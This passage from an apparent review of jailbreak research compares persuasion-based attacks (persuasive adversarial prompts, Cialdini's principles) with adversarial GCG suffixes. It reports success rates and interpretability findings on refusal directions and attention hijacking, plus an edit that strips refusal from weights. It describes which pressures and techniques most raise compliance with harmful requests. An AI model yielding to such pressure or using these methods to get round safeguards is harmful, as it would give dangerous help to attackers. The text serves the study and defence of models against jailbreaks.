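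To test the techniques in bulk, the researchers trained a version of GPT-3.5 to reword harmful requests, using 120 examples, three for each technique, all based on the same request. The trained model could then turn a new request into a persuasive adversarial prompt (PAP) using a named technique. They generated 20 PAPs for each combination of 40 techniques and 42 requests, 33,600 in total, and sent them to the ordinary GPT-3.5. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as a success.

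GPT-3.5 refused the plain requests, but persuasive adversarial prompts had some success in all 14 categories of harm. Logical appeals and endorsements by authorities were among the most effective techniques, with success rates above 60% in some categories. Threats were among the least effective. Requests about fraud and illegal activity succeeded most often, while requests for hateful or violent content succeeded less often, perhaps because developers had clearer guidelines for recognising such content.

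The best technique depended on the request. Logical appeals worked well for obtaining legal advice that only a lawyer should give, but less well for political campaign material, where negative emotional appeals did better. Training a model to resist two or three techniques therefore wouldn't solve the problem.

Some of the published examples do more than add persuasion. One, labelled a negative emotional appeal, opens with sorrow for the victims of a certain weapon and then asks for a high-level description of the chemistry, which is a milder request than the original. Another, which worked on GPT-4, is written as if by a forensic scientist who needs a social media post encouraging dangerous behaviour for prevention work. Many people would see nothing wrong in helping if this pretext were true. The success rates therefore measure a mixture of persuasion, false context and softer wording.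 The researchers found in their own check that about 93% of the PAPs applied the intended technique, but this doesn't show that the technique made them work.

### The comparison with GCG

In a second experiment, Zeng and colleagues retrained the rewording program on 230 PAPs that had succeeded and compared it with GCG on 50 harmful requests. They also included PAIR, in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a request in plain language in response to the target's answers. These were the success rates:

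| | Llama 2 7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAP | 68% | 86% | 88% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 30% | 42% | 54% | 4% | 4% |
| GCG | 16% | 86% | 0% | 0% | 4% |

PAP and GCG each had three "trials", but the word means different things for the two methods. One PAP trial goes through the 40 techniques, each in a new conversation, until one succeeds, so three trials allow up to 120 different PAPs for each request. A GCG trial is a whole search, which normally ends in a single suffix. Zeng and colleagues point out that such a search often has more than 40 steps of its own, but those steps took place on an open model, so GPT-4 received only a handful of suffixes for each request.

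This could matter a great deal. If every PAP had the same chance of success, *p*, then a 68% success rate in 120 tries requires

1 − (1 − *p*)^120 = 0.68

which gives *p* = 0.95%. Three attempts at that rate would succeed just 2.8% of the time. The real chance per PAP was probably well above this minimum, since some techniques did so well in the scan of GPT-3.5. Still, the table can't show which method is better per attempt.

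The GCG figures may also understate how well GCG works. Zou and colleagues had reported 56% on the same Llama 2 model for suffixes made for one request each, although with a different judge. On GPT-4 they had reported 46.9%, counting a request as a success if any of several suffixes worked, and Zeng and colleagues suggest that OpenAI had added protections since. If so, the experiment compared a new attack with one that OpenAI had had months to study. With 50 requests, the 4% for GCG on Claude 2 is only two successes, so the only safe conclusion about Claude is that every method did badly.

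Alizadeh Noughabi, Serbanescu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks*, ran a comparison that avoids the 40-to-one problem. They used only one PAP technique, logical appeal, on 520 requests to six open models:

| | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma 3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 19.4% | 1.5% | 20.0% | 2.1% | 21.4% | 0.8% |
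| GCG | 46.0% | 4.4% | 12.7% | 7.7% | 22.7% | 1.4% |
| Logical appeal | 71.0% | 31.0% | 42.3% | 33.9% | 72.5% | 39.2% |
| PAIR | 85.4% | 68.5% | 40.2% | 86.4% | 72.3% | 67.1% |

Logical appeal beat GCG on every model. But compared with the request alone, GCG did worse on Llama 3 and hardly better on DeepSeek-R1. Its suffixes came from a ready-made implementation, and a search run on each model might have found much better ones. The results fit the general pattern that plain-language attacks transfer between models more easily than suffixes do. They are weaker evidence about which attack is stronger when the attacker has the model's weights.

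Zeng and colleagues also suggested that more capable models might be easier to persuade because they understand persuasion better. With ten trials, PAPs succeeded on at least 92% of requests to Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. With three trials, they succeeded on 88% of requests to GPT-4 and 86% to GPT-3.5, a difference of one request. These models date from 2023. The researchers told Meta and OpenAI about the attack before publishing it and warned readers that the PAPs might already have stopped working.

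### Seven principles against reasoning models

*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), published in May 2026, reports the largest controlled experiment on persuading chatbots. The researchers, who included the psychologist Robert Cialdini, tested his seven principles of persuasion on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which can reason before they answer. They compared each persuasive message with a control message of similar length and tone that left the principle out.

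In every conversation, the researchers asked a model how to make a regulated substance. They took candidates from US government lists, tried each one on the models, and kept six that the models sometimes refused and sometimes helped with. They ran 500 conversations for each combination of three models, six substances, seven principles and two wordings, or 126,000 in total. Another language model graded the answers as refusals, partial answers or full answers. As a check, two people graded a sample of 70 conversations, and their grades correlated with the model's at about 0.73, which is good but leaves room for error.

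Compliance rose from 35.3% with the control wordings to 51.3% with the persuasive ones. According to Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, these figures count compliance "in some capacity", so they should not be read as the share of conversations that produced a complete recipe. All seven principles had a positive effect:

| Principle | What the persuasive wording changed | Control | Persuasive | Rise (points) |
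|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The model first answered an easier, related question | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Unity | A sister asked, instead of a stranger | 23% | 45% | 22 |
| Social proof | Students were said to look for such methods often | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Authority | A famous scientist asked, instead of a stranger | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Scarcity | The system was about to restart | 54% | 63% | 9 |
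| Liking | The user praised the model's explanations | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | The user had copied out notes by hand, instead of photographing them | 24% | 31% | 7 |

Commitment accounts for about a third of the average effect, and without it the average rise would be 12 points instead of 16. Plain flattery, the clearest case of pressure without a reason, was one of the two weakest. The authority and unity wordings were small pieces of role-play, since they cast the model as a chemistry student and described who was approaching. Readers would recognize the scene as fiction because a long-dead scientist could not be using the chatbot. Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the principles, because another wording of the same principle might have done much better or worse.

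Results also differed widely between models and substances, which the averages don't show. Knowledge at Wharton reports that, for one steroid, replacing the stranger with a sister raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance from 6% to 66%. Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the rises were statistically significant.

The choice of substances limits what we can infer from the 16 points about more dangerous requests. The researchers deliberately picked borderline cases, which was sensible because persuasion can't measurably affect a request that always succeeds or always fails. But persuasion may be much less effective on a request that a model refuses every time. All three models are also among their companies' smaller, cheaper ones, and stronger models have come out since.

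### Was persuasion the cause?

Compliance with the control wordings, which were supposed to contain no persuasion, ranged from 19% to 57%. This 38-point spread is more than twice the average effect of persuasion and slightly larger than the effect of commitment. Wording details not intended to persuade evidently affect compliance at least as much as the principles do.

The control for commitment was the bare question, and it obtained compliance 47% of the time. Four of the seven persuasive wordings (authority, liking, reciprocity and unity) obtained compliance less often than that on the same models and substances, even though persuasion raised compliance compared with the matched controls.

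Perhaps the staging lowered compliance and the persuasive detail restored some of it. A stranger who asks a student how to make a controlled drug is suspicious. Replacing the stranger with a sister adds a family tie but also removes the suspicion, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. The social proof control has the opposite problem, because it already described the synthesis as a common topic in university courses, which makes the request look legitimate. It had the highest compliance of any control.

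The comparison within each pair is still valid. With 9,000 conversations on each side, chance can't explain a difference of even seven points, so the change in wording must have caused it. It remains uncertain whether the wording worked *because* it expressed authority or unity. For that question, the relevant sample is seven pairs of messages, not 126,000 conversations. If changes of wording were equally likely to help or hurt, the probability that all seven would help is (1/2)^7, or 1 in 128. That is decent evidence for persuasion, provided the researchers didn't choose wordings they already knew to work.

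Meincke and Shapiro do seem to have adjusted at least some of their prompts. They told Dolan that obvious tactics often backfired on newer models, which "will rebel against it and do the opposite", so they had to make the time pressure less conspicuous. The 16 points may therefore be closer to what a patient persuader can achieve than to what an ordinary user would get by flattering a chatbot or inventing a deadline. A stronger test would use dozens of persuasive wordings for each principle and dozens of neutral ones, and check whether the difference between the two groups exceeded the ordinary variation between wordings.

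### The 2025 pilot

The same group's earlier experiment shows the effect of neutral wording even more dramatically. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, tested GPT-4o mini, a small model that doesn't reason before answering, in 28,000 conversations. Half asked the model to insult the user, and half asked how to make a common local anaesthetic. Persuasion raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%:

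| Principle | Insult, control | Insult, persuasive | Drug, control | Drug, persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 31.9% | 72.4% | 4.7% | 95.2% |
| Commitment | 18.8% | 100.0% | 0.7% | 100.0% |
| Liking | 28.3% | 49.6% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Reciprocity | 12.2% | 22.5% | 85.4% | 92.3% |
| Scarcity | 13.2% | 85.1% | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Social proof | 90.4% | 95.8% | 1.0% | 17.5% |
| Unity | 2.1% | 46.5% | 29.6% | 54.2% |

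For the drug request, compliance with the controls alone ranged from 0.7% to 99.9%. The bare question got 0.7%. The control that got 99.9% remarked on how impressive humans are compared with other animals, asked for a favour and introduced the request as a chemistry question. Flattery didn't raise compliance further, since it was already almost 100%. Mentioning chemistry can't fully explain the high rate, because the authority control mentioned it too and got 4.7%. The bare question did worst of all the drug controls in this experiment but better than most in the 2026 experiment, so whatever makes one neutral wording work better than another apparently doesn't carry over from model to model.

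Some of the controls also weren't neutral. In the authority pair, the persuasive message said a famous AI developer had assured the user that the model would help, while the control attributed the same assurance to someone with no knowledge of AI. Citing such a person may make the model less likely to comply than citing no one, which would explain part of the 90-point gap for the drug request. The commitment result is the clearest because its control was the bare question.

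Meincke and colleagues found smaller effects in further tests. With three other insults and two other drugs, the average rise in compliance on GPT-4o mini was 28 percentage points. Commitment was still the most reliable principle, but the order of the others varied by request. They then tried the same wordings on the larger GPT-4o. In 22 of the 49 combinations of request and principle, the model either always complied with the control, which left no room for a rise, or never complied with either version. In the other 27, compliance rose from 23% to 33%. If the 22 count as no change, the average rise over all 49 was about 6 points.

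The fall from 39 points in 2025 to 16 in 2026 isn't clear evidence of progress, because the two experiments used different requests, wordings and grading scales. Meincke and colleagues do think that reasoning models are more resistant, and the reasoning of the models they tested sometimes mentioned the user's attempts at flattery. But the small effect on GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering, suggests that other things can reduce the effect too.

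### Models differ in what moves them

Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues looked for a "persuasive fingerprint", a pattern of susceptibility that would distinguish one model from another. They had a language model without refusal training rewrite each of the 520 requests once for each of Cialdini's seven principles. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much harmful information it contained, and the researchers ranked the principles by average score.

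Scarcity ranked first for Vicuna, Llama 2 and Llama 3, authority for Gemma 3 and Phi-4, and unity for DeepSeek-R1. Reciprocity ranked last for every model except Llama 3, for which authority was last. These rankings come from one rewriting program and one set of requests. On Llama 2 and Llama 3, the average score for persuasive prompts was below 0.08, so tiny differences could have decided the order there. The rankings may not be stable traits of the models, but they suggest that no single principle is especially effective against all models.

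Commitment ranked fifth or sixth for all six models, even though it was the strongest principle in both experiments by Meincke and colleagues. This is probably because Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues put everything into one message, where they could mention consistency but couldn't get the model to answer an easier question first. Zeng and colleagues also used single messages, and acknowledged that techniques such as foot-in-the-door depend on a conversation. Tests with single messages may therefore have underestimated the effect of gradual commitment.

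Persuasion also raised the success rate on all six models, such as from 0.8% to 29.4% on Phi-4 and from 20.0% to 45.8% on Llama 3. But persuasion counted as successful if any of the seven persuasive versions worked, while the plain request was tried only once. Seven independent tries at 20% would succeed up to 79% of the time, so repetition alone could explain the whole rise on Llama 3, and also on Vicuna and DeepSeek-R1. It can't explain the rise on Phi-4, where seven plain tries would succeed at most about 5% of the time, or on Llama 2 and Gemma 3. The evidence that persuasion itself matters is therefore strongest for the models that refused plain requests most reliably.

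One of the "harmful" requests in the data set is for a tool for evading government censorship and surveillance. The unity version appeals for solidarity in the fight for online freedom. Many people would consider that a good argument, so a model that changed its answer because of it might have been legitimately persuaded.

### The "parahuman" account

Meincke and colleagues call the models' behaviour "parahuman", meaning that it closely imitates human motivation and behaviour. The term doesn't imply that the models feel anything. The researchers don't know exactly why persuasion works, but they suggest that it starts with the enormous amount of human writing that models learn from, in which people often defer to experts, return favours and treat family better than strangers. By learning to predict such text, a model learns that certain social cues tend to come before agreement. In later training,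 people reward answers that seem polite and cooperative, and may unintentionally reward giving in to social pressure as well.

This fits the finding that reasoning reduces the effect without removing it, since the habit would come from training and not from an argument that the model could examine and reject. Meincke and Shapiro also told Dolan that a model was more likely to do something when told that a survey of people favoured it, but that a survey of AIs had no effect. A program that had learned from human writing might well behave this way. The survey result can't hold for every model, however, because the social proof messages in the 2025 pilot described how many *AI models* had complied, and they raised GPT-4o mini's compliance with the drug request from 1.0% to 17.5%.

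The commitment results may arise simply because the model's earlier answers are part of the text it continues. Once it has explained one synthesis, explaining another is a likely continuation, whether or not the model has anything like a person's wish to be consistent. Qi and colleagues found a similar effect when they wrote the first few words of a harmful answer for a model and let it continue.

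The comparison with humans also lacks data from people. Meincke and colleagues did not try their messages on people, and the effects in the pilot were about ten times as large as those typical of social science experiments. A person who answered a question 5% of the time for one caller and 95% of the time for another, because the second mentioned a celebrity, would be unusually gullible. Zeng and colleagues likewise left open whether their PAPs would persuade a person to reveal the same information.

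## What each kind of attack does inside the model

Success rates don't show how an attack works inside the model. A false story and a string of gibberish might both succeed by weakening the same signal, or they might work in completely different ways. Researchers can investigate this on open models, where they can record and change every number the model computes.

### Reading and editing activations

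A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers called its activations. Gemma 7B, for example, has 28 layers and uses 3,072 numbers per token. In each layer, components called attention heads add information from earlier tokens to each token's list, and other components then transform each list separately. Information moves between tokens only through attention, so a suffix can influence the answer only that way.

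The simplest tool for studying activations is a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict something from them, such as whether the model will refuse. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and see whether the answer changes. They can strengthen or remove a particular pattern, block attention between two parts of the prompt, or use patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another.

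Where researchers look in the prompt also matters. Chat software adds a few fixed tokens after the user's message to mark where it ends and where the answer should begin. In a suffix attack, the model therefore reads the harmful request, then the suffix, then these closing tokens before it starts to write. Much of the decision to refuse forms at the closing tokens, even though they have no content of their own.

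### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that they could switch refusals on and off by changing one pattern in a model's activations. They studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the activations over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, and took the difference:

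r = (average for harmful instructions) − (average for harmless instructions)

They calculated this at every layer and every closing token, and kept the version that controlled refusals best on a separate set of instructions. The result is the model's refusal direction. To remove it from a token's activations *x*, they used the formula

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

where r̂ is *r* scaled to a length of one, and x · r̂ measures how strongly the pattern is present in *x*. Suppose a model had only two numbers per token, which averaged (5, 2) for harmful instructions and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The difference is (4, 0), so r̂ is (1, 0). Removing it from (5, 2) leaves (0, 2). The first number, which had distinguished harmful from harmless instructions, is gone, and the second is unchanged.

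When the researchers removed the refusal direction at every layer and token, the models answered many harmful requests they had previously refused. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. The researchers could also edit a model's weights so that it never represented this direction. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the edit cost less than $5 of computing. The edited models did about as well as before on most tests of knowledge and reasoning.

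The single direction doesn't fully explain refusal, however. The edited Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of requests without its usual system prompt (a standing instruction from the developer, placed before the conversation), but to only 22.6% with it. Something other than the refusal direction was apparently still preventing harmful answers. Arditi and colleagues also caution that the name "refusal direction" describes only what the direction does, and that it might represent something like "danger".

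Researchers ran Qwen 1.8B on 128 harmful instructions three times: with no suffix, with an adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The refusal direction was strong with no suffix and with the random one, but with the adversarial suffix it was about as weak as for harmless instructions.

The eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally attended to the harmful request. The adversarial suffix shifted much of their attention to itself, and their contribution fell sharply. This was a single suffix on one very small model, so the result may not hold for other suffixes or models.

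### A separate signal for harmfulness

Models nearly always refuse ordinary harmful requests, so it is hard to tell whether a pattern in the activations reflects the harm or the refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished the two by studying harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the user's message, the activations for accepted harmful requests resembled those for other harmful requests, which suggests that they reflected the content of the request. By the last closing token after the message, they resembled those for other accepted requests and so reflected how the model was about to respond.

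The researchers defined a harmfulness direction from the activations at the end of the user's message. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Deleting the closing tokens made models refuse much less often.

To check that the two directions had different effects, the researchers followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a request about baking a cake, the model replied "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed this to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it as "No". For a request about making a weapon, the model replied "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction changed the reply to "No", meaning that the request was harmless. This would be hard to explain if the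 refusal direction represented harm.

It is less clear that the refusal direction represents a decision to decline. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* objected that answering "No" to a question isn't the same as refusing to answer it. The researchers replied that the direction may work at a shallower level, by making words associated with refusal more likely.

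### How a suffix takes over attention

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif studied suffixes on a much larger scale in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025). They ran GCG 300 times on Gemma 2 2B, each time for a different request, and also kept suffixes from intermediate steps of the searches, for a total of 1,200. They paired each suffix with each of 741 harmful requests, which gave nearly 900,000 prompts. Most of the suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20–60%, even though each search had targeted only one request.

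To find out which connections mattered, the researchers took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked attention from the suffix to one later part of the text at a time. Nearly every jailbreak failed when they blocked attention to the prompt's closing tokens, but only some failed when they blocked it to the opening words of the answer. The suffix evidently has most of its effect before the model writes anything.

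GCG suffixes help an attacker by doing more than making the model begin with "Sure, here is", the kind of opening GCG's search optimizes for. To test for this, Ben-Tov and colleagues wrote the agreeable opening into the answer themselves and blocked the same connection again. For most suffixes, more than 60% of the jailbreaks still failed. The prewritten opening was also more effective with a GCG suffix than with a row of exclamation marks.

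The researchers also ran the reverse experiment on 300 pairs of jailbreak prompts. Both prompts in a pair made the same harmful request, but one had failed and the other had succeeded. The researchers copied the attention heads' output at the closing tokens from the successful run into the failed one. Most of the failed jailbreaks then worked, although their text was unchanged. Also copying the outputs at the first few tokens of the answer helped only slightly more. The connection from suffix to closing tokens is therefore nearly necessary for these jailbreaks and usually sufficient.

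To measure how strongly a suffix affects the closing tokens, they defined a dominance score. At each layer, every earlier token contributes a list of numbers to the attention output at the last closing token. Let *Y* be the sum of all these contributions, and *Y_S* the part that comes from the suffix. The suffix's dominance is

D = (Y_S · Y) / (Y · Y)

The suffix's dominance is the share of the total output that comes from the suffix, counting only what points the same way as the total. The shares of all the tokens add up to 1. Suppose the suffix contributes (4, 1), the harmful request (1, −1) and all other tokens (−1, 3). The total, Y, is (4, 3), and Y · Y is 25. The suffix's dominance is (4×4 + 1×3)/25 = 0.76. The request's is (1×4 − 1×3)/25 = 0.04, so it has almost no influence at that point.

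Something similar happens in Gemma 2. In one example, the suffix became the dominant influence on the output after about layer 15, while the influence of the harmful request had been fading since about layer 7. The researchers compared GCG suffixes with other additions to 30 harmful requests, including random words, irrelevant facts and instructions about style. Averaged over the upper half of the layers, GCG suffixes were more than 1.5 times as dominant as the other additions.

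Dominance also helps explain why some suffixes are more universal. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between dominance at layer 20 and the share of requests on which a suffix worked was 0.55. It was 0.62 in a smaller test on Qwen2.5, at a nearby layer. These correlations are moderate, so other properties of a suffix must matter as well. The pattern remained when the researchers looked only at attempts that the model had refused, so it isn't just a side effect of success.

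An experiment by Ben-Tov and colleagues supports the causal explanation. They weakened the strongest 1% of connections between the user's message and the closing tokens to a tenth of their strength. On prompts chosen to have a 60% success rate, this reduced the rate to 9% on Gemma 2, 16% on Qwen2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1. The models' scores on ordinary tasks fell by about two points at most.

The handwritten jailbreak in the comparison with other additions was a blunt order to begin with an agreeable phrase and answer without deviating, with no false identity, reason or emotional appeal. We therefore can't use the factor of 1.5 to compare GCG with persuasion. That comparison would also be hard to make, because a persuasive rewording often changes the request itself, and there is no separate suffix whose share of attention we could measure. Dominance also measures only how much the suffix contributes,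 not what the contribution does. A long, harmless digression might dominate the output without making the model more likely to comply.

### What different jailbreaks have in common

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, looked for a shared mechanism across 26 types of jailbreak, including GCG suffixes, personas, requests for a poem and instructions about the format of the answer. For each type that worked reasonably well, they measured how adding the jailbreak to a request changed the activations at the end of the user's message. They averaged this change over 282 requests to get a "jailbreak vector" for that type.

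The vectors for different types of jailbreak pointed in broadly similar directions. On the four models that were easiest to jailbreak, their average cosine similarity was between 0.49 and 0.66. Subtracting the vector for one type usually stopped jailbreaks of other types. Subtracting the GCG vector stopped every jailbreak it was tried on, including the readable ones.

Next, the researchers asked whether the shared component was a reduction in perceived harmfulness. ("Perceived" is shorthand here for how strongly the harmfulness direction is present. It doesn't imply awareness.) They removed the harmfulness direction from each jailbreak vector and repeated the experiment. These are the success rates on five of the seven models, for jailbreaks that had all succeeded beforehand:

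| Model | After subtracting a jailbreak vector | After subtracting it without the harmfulness part | After subtracting a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2% | 48% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2% | 40% | 57% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0% | 30% | 61% |
| MPT 7B | 5% | 7% | 71% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 58% | 80% |

Without the harmfulness part, the vectors were much less effective on every model except MPT 7B, but still more effective than random ones. Lower perceived harmfulness therefore seems to be a large part of what these jailbreaks have in common, but not all of it. It also doesn't determine how well a jailbreak works, since one persona prompt reduced perceived harmfulness relatively little on Qwen1.5 but succeeded about 96% of the time.

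The experiment is weaker evidence for a shared cause than it may seem. Subtracting a vector that includes "less harmful than usual" in effect makes the model represent the request as more harmful, which should encourage refusal however the jailbreak worked. The interventions were also fairly crude. Subtracting the vectors lowered Qwen1.5's accuracy on a general knowledge test by 16 points, and even random vectors stopped between a fifth and almost half of the jailbreaks in the table.

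In *JailbreakLens*, He, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested seven attack methods, including GCG and the rewriting method PAIR, on five models and also found a common pattern. Successful prompts moved the activations towards those of safe requests, strengthened components that favour agreement and weakened components that favour refusal. But the researchers trained their probes to separate safe prompts, which a model usually accepts, from harmful ones, which it usually refuses. The probes may therefore have picked up a mixture of perceived harmfulness and refusal.

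The best evidence for *different* mechanisms comes from *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2024). The researchers made 10,800 jailbreak attempts with 35 methods and trained probes to predict from the model's activations which attempts would succeed. Probes trained on examples of every method were right at least 70% of the time on all five models, and over 80% on three. When probes were tested on a method left out of their training, accuracy often fell below the 50% expected from guessing. In an earlier version of the experiment, on Gemma 7B alone, linear probes were 93% accurate on methods included in their training but averaged 64% on methods left out.

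If all jailbreaks worked in the same way, a probe trained on 34 methods should have recognised the 35th. However, the probes may have learned only to identify the methods in their training data. Gemma 7B's activations clustered by method, and the best method succeeded 83% of the time, while the median success rate was 4%. A probe could therefore do well on familiar methods just by identifying them, which would not help it with a new one.

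The two sets of findings are compatible if different attacks disturb the model in different ways early on but affect refusal similarly later. Kirch and colleagues would then have detected the early differences, and Ball and colleagues the later similarity. The transfer experiments by Ball, Hasrati and colleagues also suggest that different attacks have a common effect on refusal.

### Personas, rewrites and persuasion

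Separate signals for harmfulness and refusal should make it possible to distinguish deception from pressure. If a pretext deceives the model, the harmfulness signal should fall. If flattery or urgency works through pressure, the harmfulness signal should stay high while the refusal signal weakens.

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, published measurements of both signals in July 2026. They used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B and compared successful prompts from three methods: DAN, a persona prompt that casts the model as a character without rules; PAIR; and CodeAttack, which disguises a request as a programming task. They left out GCG on the grounds that Arditi and colleagues had already analysed it. On Llama they found this pattern, with a similar one on Qwen:

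| Method | Perceived harmfulness before the answer | Refusal signal before the answer | Both signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN (persona) | High | Suppressed | Strong |
| PAIR (fluent rewriting) | Suppressed | Active | Strong |
| CodeAttack (disguise as code) | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

The persona result looks like pressure, or at least not like deception, because the request still registered as harmful but the model didn't refuse. The PAIR result looks more like deception, which makes sense because a rewritten request often comes with an innocent-sounding purpose.

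But the PAIR result is also puzzling, because a model with an active refusal signal should refuse. Chua and colleagues report, as one of their main findings, that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction, although their own measurements for PAIR don't fit this. The table shows activity at one late layer, so the signal may not have affected the parts of the model that choose the first word. Or the refusal direction may be a less reliable sign of refusal than the earlier experiments suggested.

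Zhao and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison between persuasion and adversarial suffixes. They measured the model's refusal and perceived-harmfulness signals for suffixes, persuasion prompts and fixed jailbreak templates. The refusal signal was generally low for the jailbreaks, but perceived harmfulness stayed high for some. On Qwen2, a classifier based on perceived harmfulness flagged as harmful 75% of the persuasion prompts that had jailbroken the model. Llama Guard 3, a separate safety filter, flagged only 17.8%.

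This suggests that Qwen2 still detected the harm in most of the persuasion prompts, whereas Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 apparently missed it in the PAIR rewrites. The attacks, models and measurement methods all differed, and any of these could explain the disagreement. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives some reason to think the choice of model matters. The study gave two models harmful requests reworded to look harmless, and used a tool that separates activations into many features. Refusal features changed little when an attempt failed and more when it succeeded, but the features linked to harm behaved differently in the two models.

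A better test would try Zeng and colleagues' 40 persuasion techniques on one model and measure both signals for each. If the distinction between deception and pressure holds inside the model, misrepresentation should lower perceived harmfulness more than compliments do. The experiment could also include GCG suffixes for the same requests. No published study seems to have done this, or to have measured attention hijacking for persuasion prompts.

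The best-supported common factor so far is a weaker refusal signal just before the answer, though PAIR may be an exception. Suffixes seem to weaken this signal by drawing the model's attention away from the request. A persona can weaken it even when the model still registers the request as harmful, while some fluent rewrites make the request register as less harmful. It isn't clear whether suffixes also lower perceived harmfulness. Ball and colleagues found that GCG suffixes reduced it in several models, but Arditi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in *Representation Engineering* (2023) in which suffixes barely affected it.

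### Why late recognition doesn't stop the answer

In the *HARC* measurements, the harmfulness and refusal signals became strong again once the model was writing its answer to a DAN or PAIR prompt, but the model kept going. The likely reason is the shallow refusal training that Qi and colleagues described. This training mostly teaches a model to refuse at the start of a response and gives it little practice at stopping partway through a harmful answer, and the model has already begun to comply by the time the harmfulness signal returns.

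A persuasion jailbreak therefore only has to lower perceived harmfulness, or the refusal signal, until the answer begins, not for the whole answer. This may be why a flimsy story can be enough. The details of a weapon are as recognisable in a grandmother's bedtime story as in a manual, but the model has already started answering by the time it generates them.

For suffixes, the patching experiment by Ben-Tov and colleagues shows the same weakness inside the model. Changing the attention outputs at a few closing tokens was usually enough to turn a refusal into a full harmful answer, and nothing later in the model's processing corrected it. But their tests with ready-written openings also show that the suffix does more than influence the first few words of the answer, because blocking it still made a difference when the researchers had supplied those words.

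Gradual commitment could work differently, because the model's earlier answers become part of the prompt and might affect the refusal signal before the new answer begins. Ball and colleagues excluded multi-turn jailbreaks, and suggested that some jailbreaks built on many examples may involve quite different processes. This gap is important because commitment had the largest effect in both persuasion experiments by Meincke and colleagues.

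### From small models to frontier models

Nearly all of this research uses small open models. The detailed work on attention hijacking used models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and the comparison of 35 jailbreak methods used models with 3 to 8 billion. The size has hardly changed since. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (November 2026) extracts refusal directions from Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Even in these two models, the researchers read the signal at different positions, using the last token of the prompt in Qwen and the fifth from last in Llama.

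Some of the findings hold for larger models. Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in models of up to 72 billion parameters, from five model families. Chua and colleagues found that harmfulness and refusal separate at about the same relative depth in the 8-billion and 70-billion versions of Llama 3.1. Despite this similarity, CodeAttack succeeded 69% of the time on the larger version, compared with 35% on the smaller one. Chua and colleagues suggest that larger models understand disguised requests better.

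Arditi and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to the leading commercial models, and outsiders can't check without access to the weights. The evidence on suffixes is especially limited because GCG suffixes from small models almost never work on these systems, so there are few successful attacks to explain. Many current models also reason at length before answering, so the closing tokens come before the reasoning instead of directly before the answer. A suffix might still steer the reasoning, but we can't tell from experiments on small chat models how often it would succeed.

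## Which defences stop which attacks, and which attacks are used

A defence that stops adversarial suffixes but not persuasion probably depends on something that only suffixes have. This might be high perplexity or sensitivity to small changes. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, August 2026), an audit of jailbreak defences, reports that about 90% of GCG strings have a perplexity above 1,000, and that changing 10% of their characters cuts their success rate to below 1%. It takes each figure from a 2023 paper that proposed a defence based on that property.

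### Filtering out improbable text

A perplexity filter scores every prompt with a language model and blocks those whose perplexity is above a threshold. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, ran GCG on Vicuna 7B and used GPT-2 to score all 1,407 resulting prompts, whether or not they would have jailbroken a model. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000. Some of the others still ended in the row of exclamation marks that GCG starts from. Excluding those, every prompt scored above 200.

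Some harmless prompts score even higher. GPT-2 can assign low probabilities to computer code, mathematics, misspellings, languages other than English and very short prompts. Even a fairly low rate of false alarms is a serious problem when most users are harmless. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 contains a suffix, and a filter catches every suffix but also blocks 7% of harmless prompts, roughly the rate Alon and Kamfonas cite for another team's filters. The filter would block about 70 harmless prompts for every attack.

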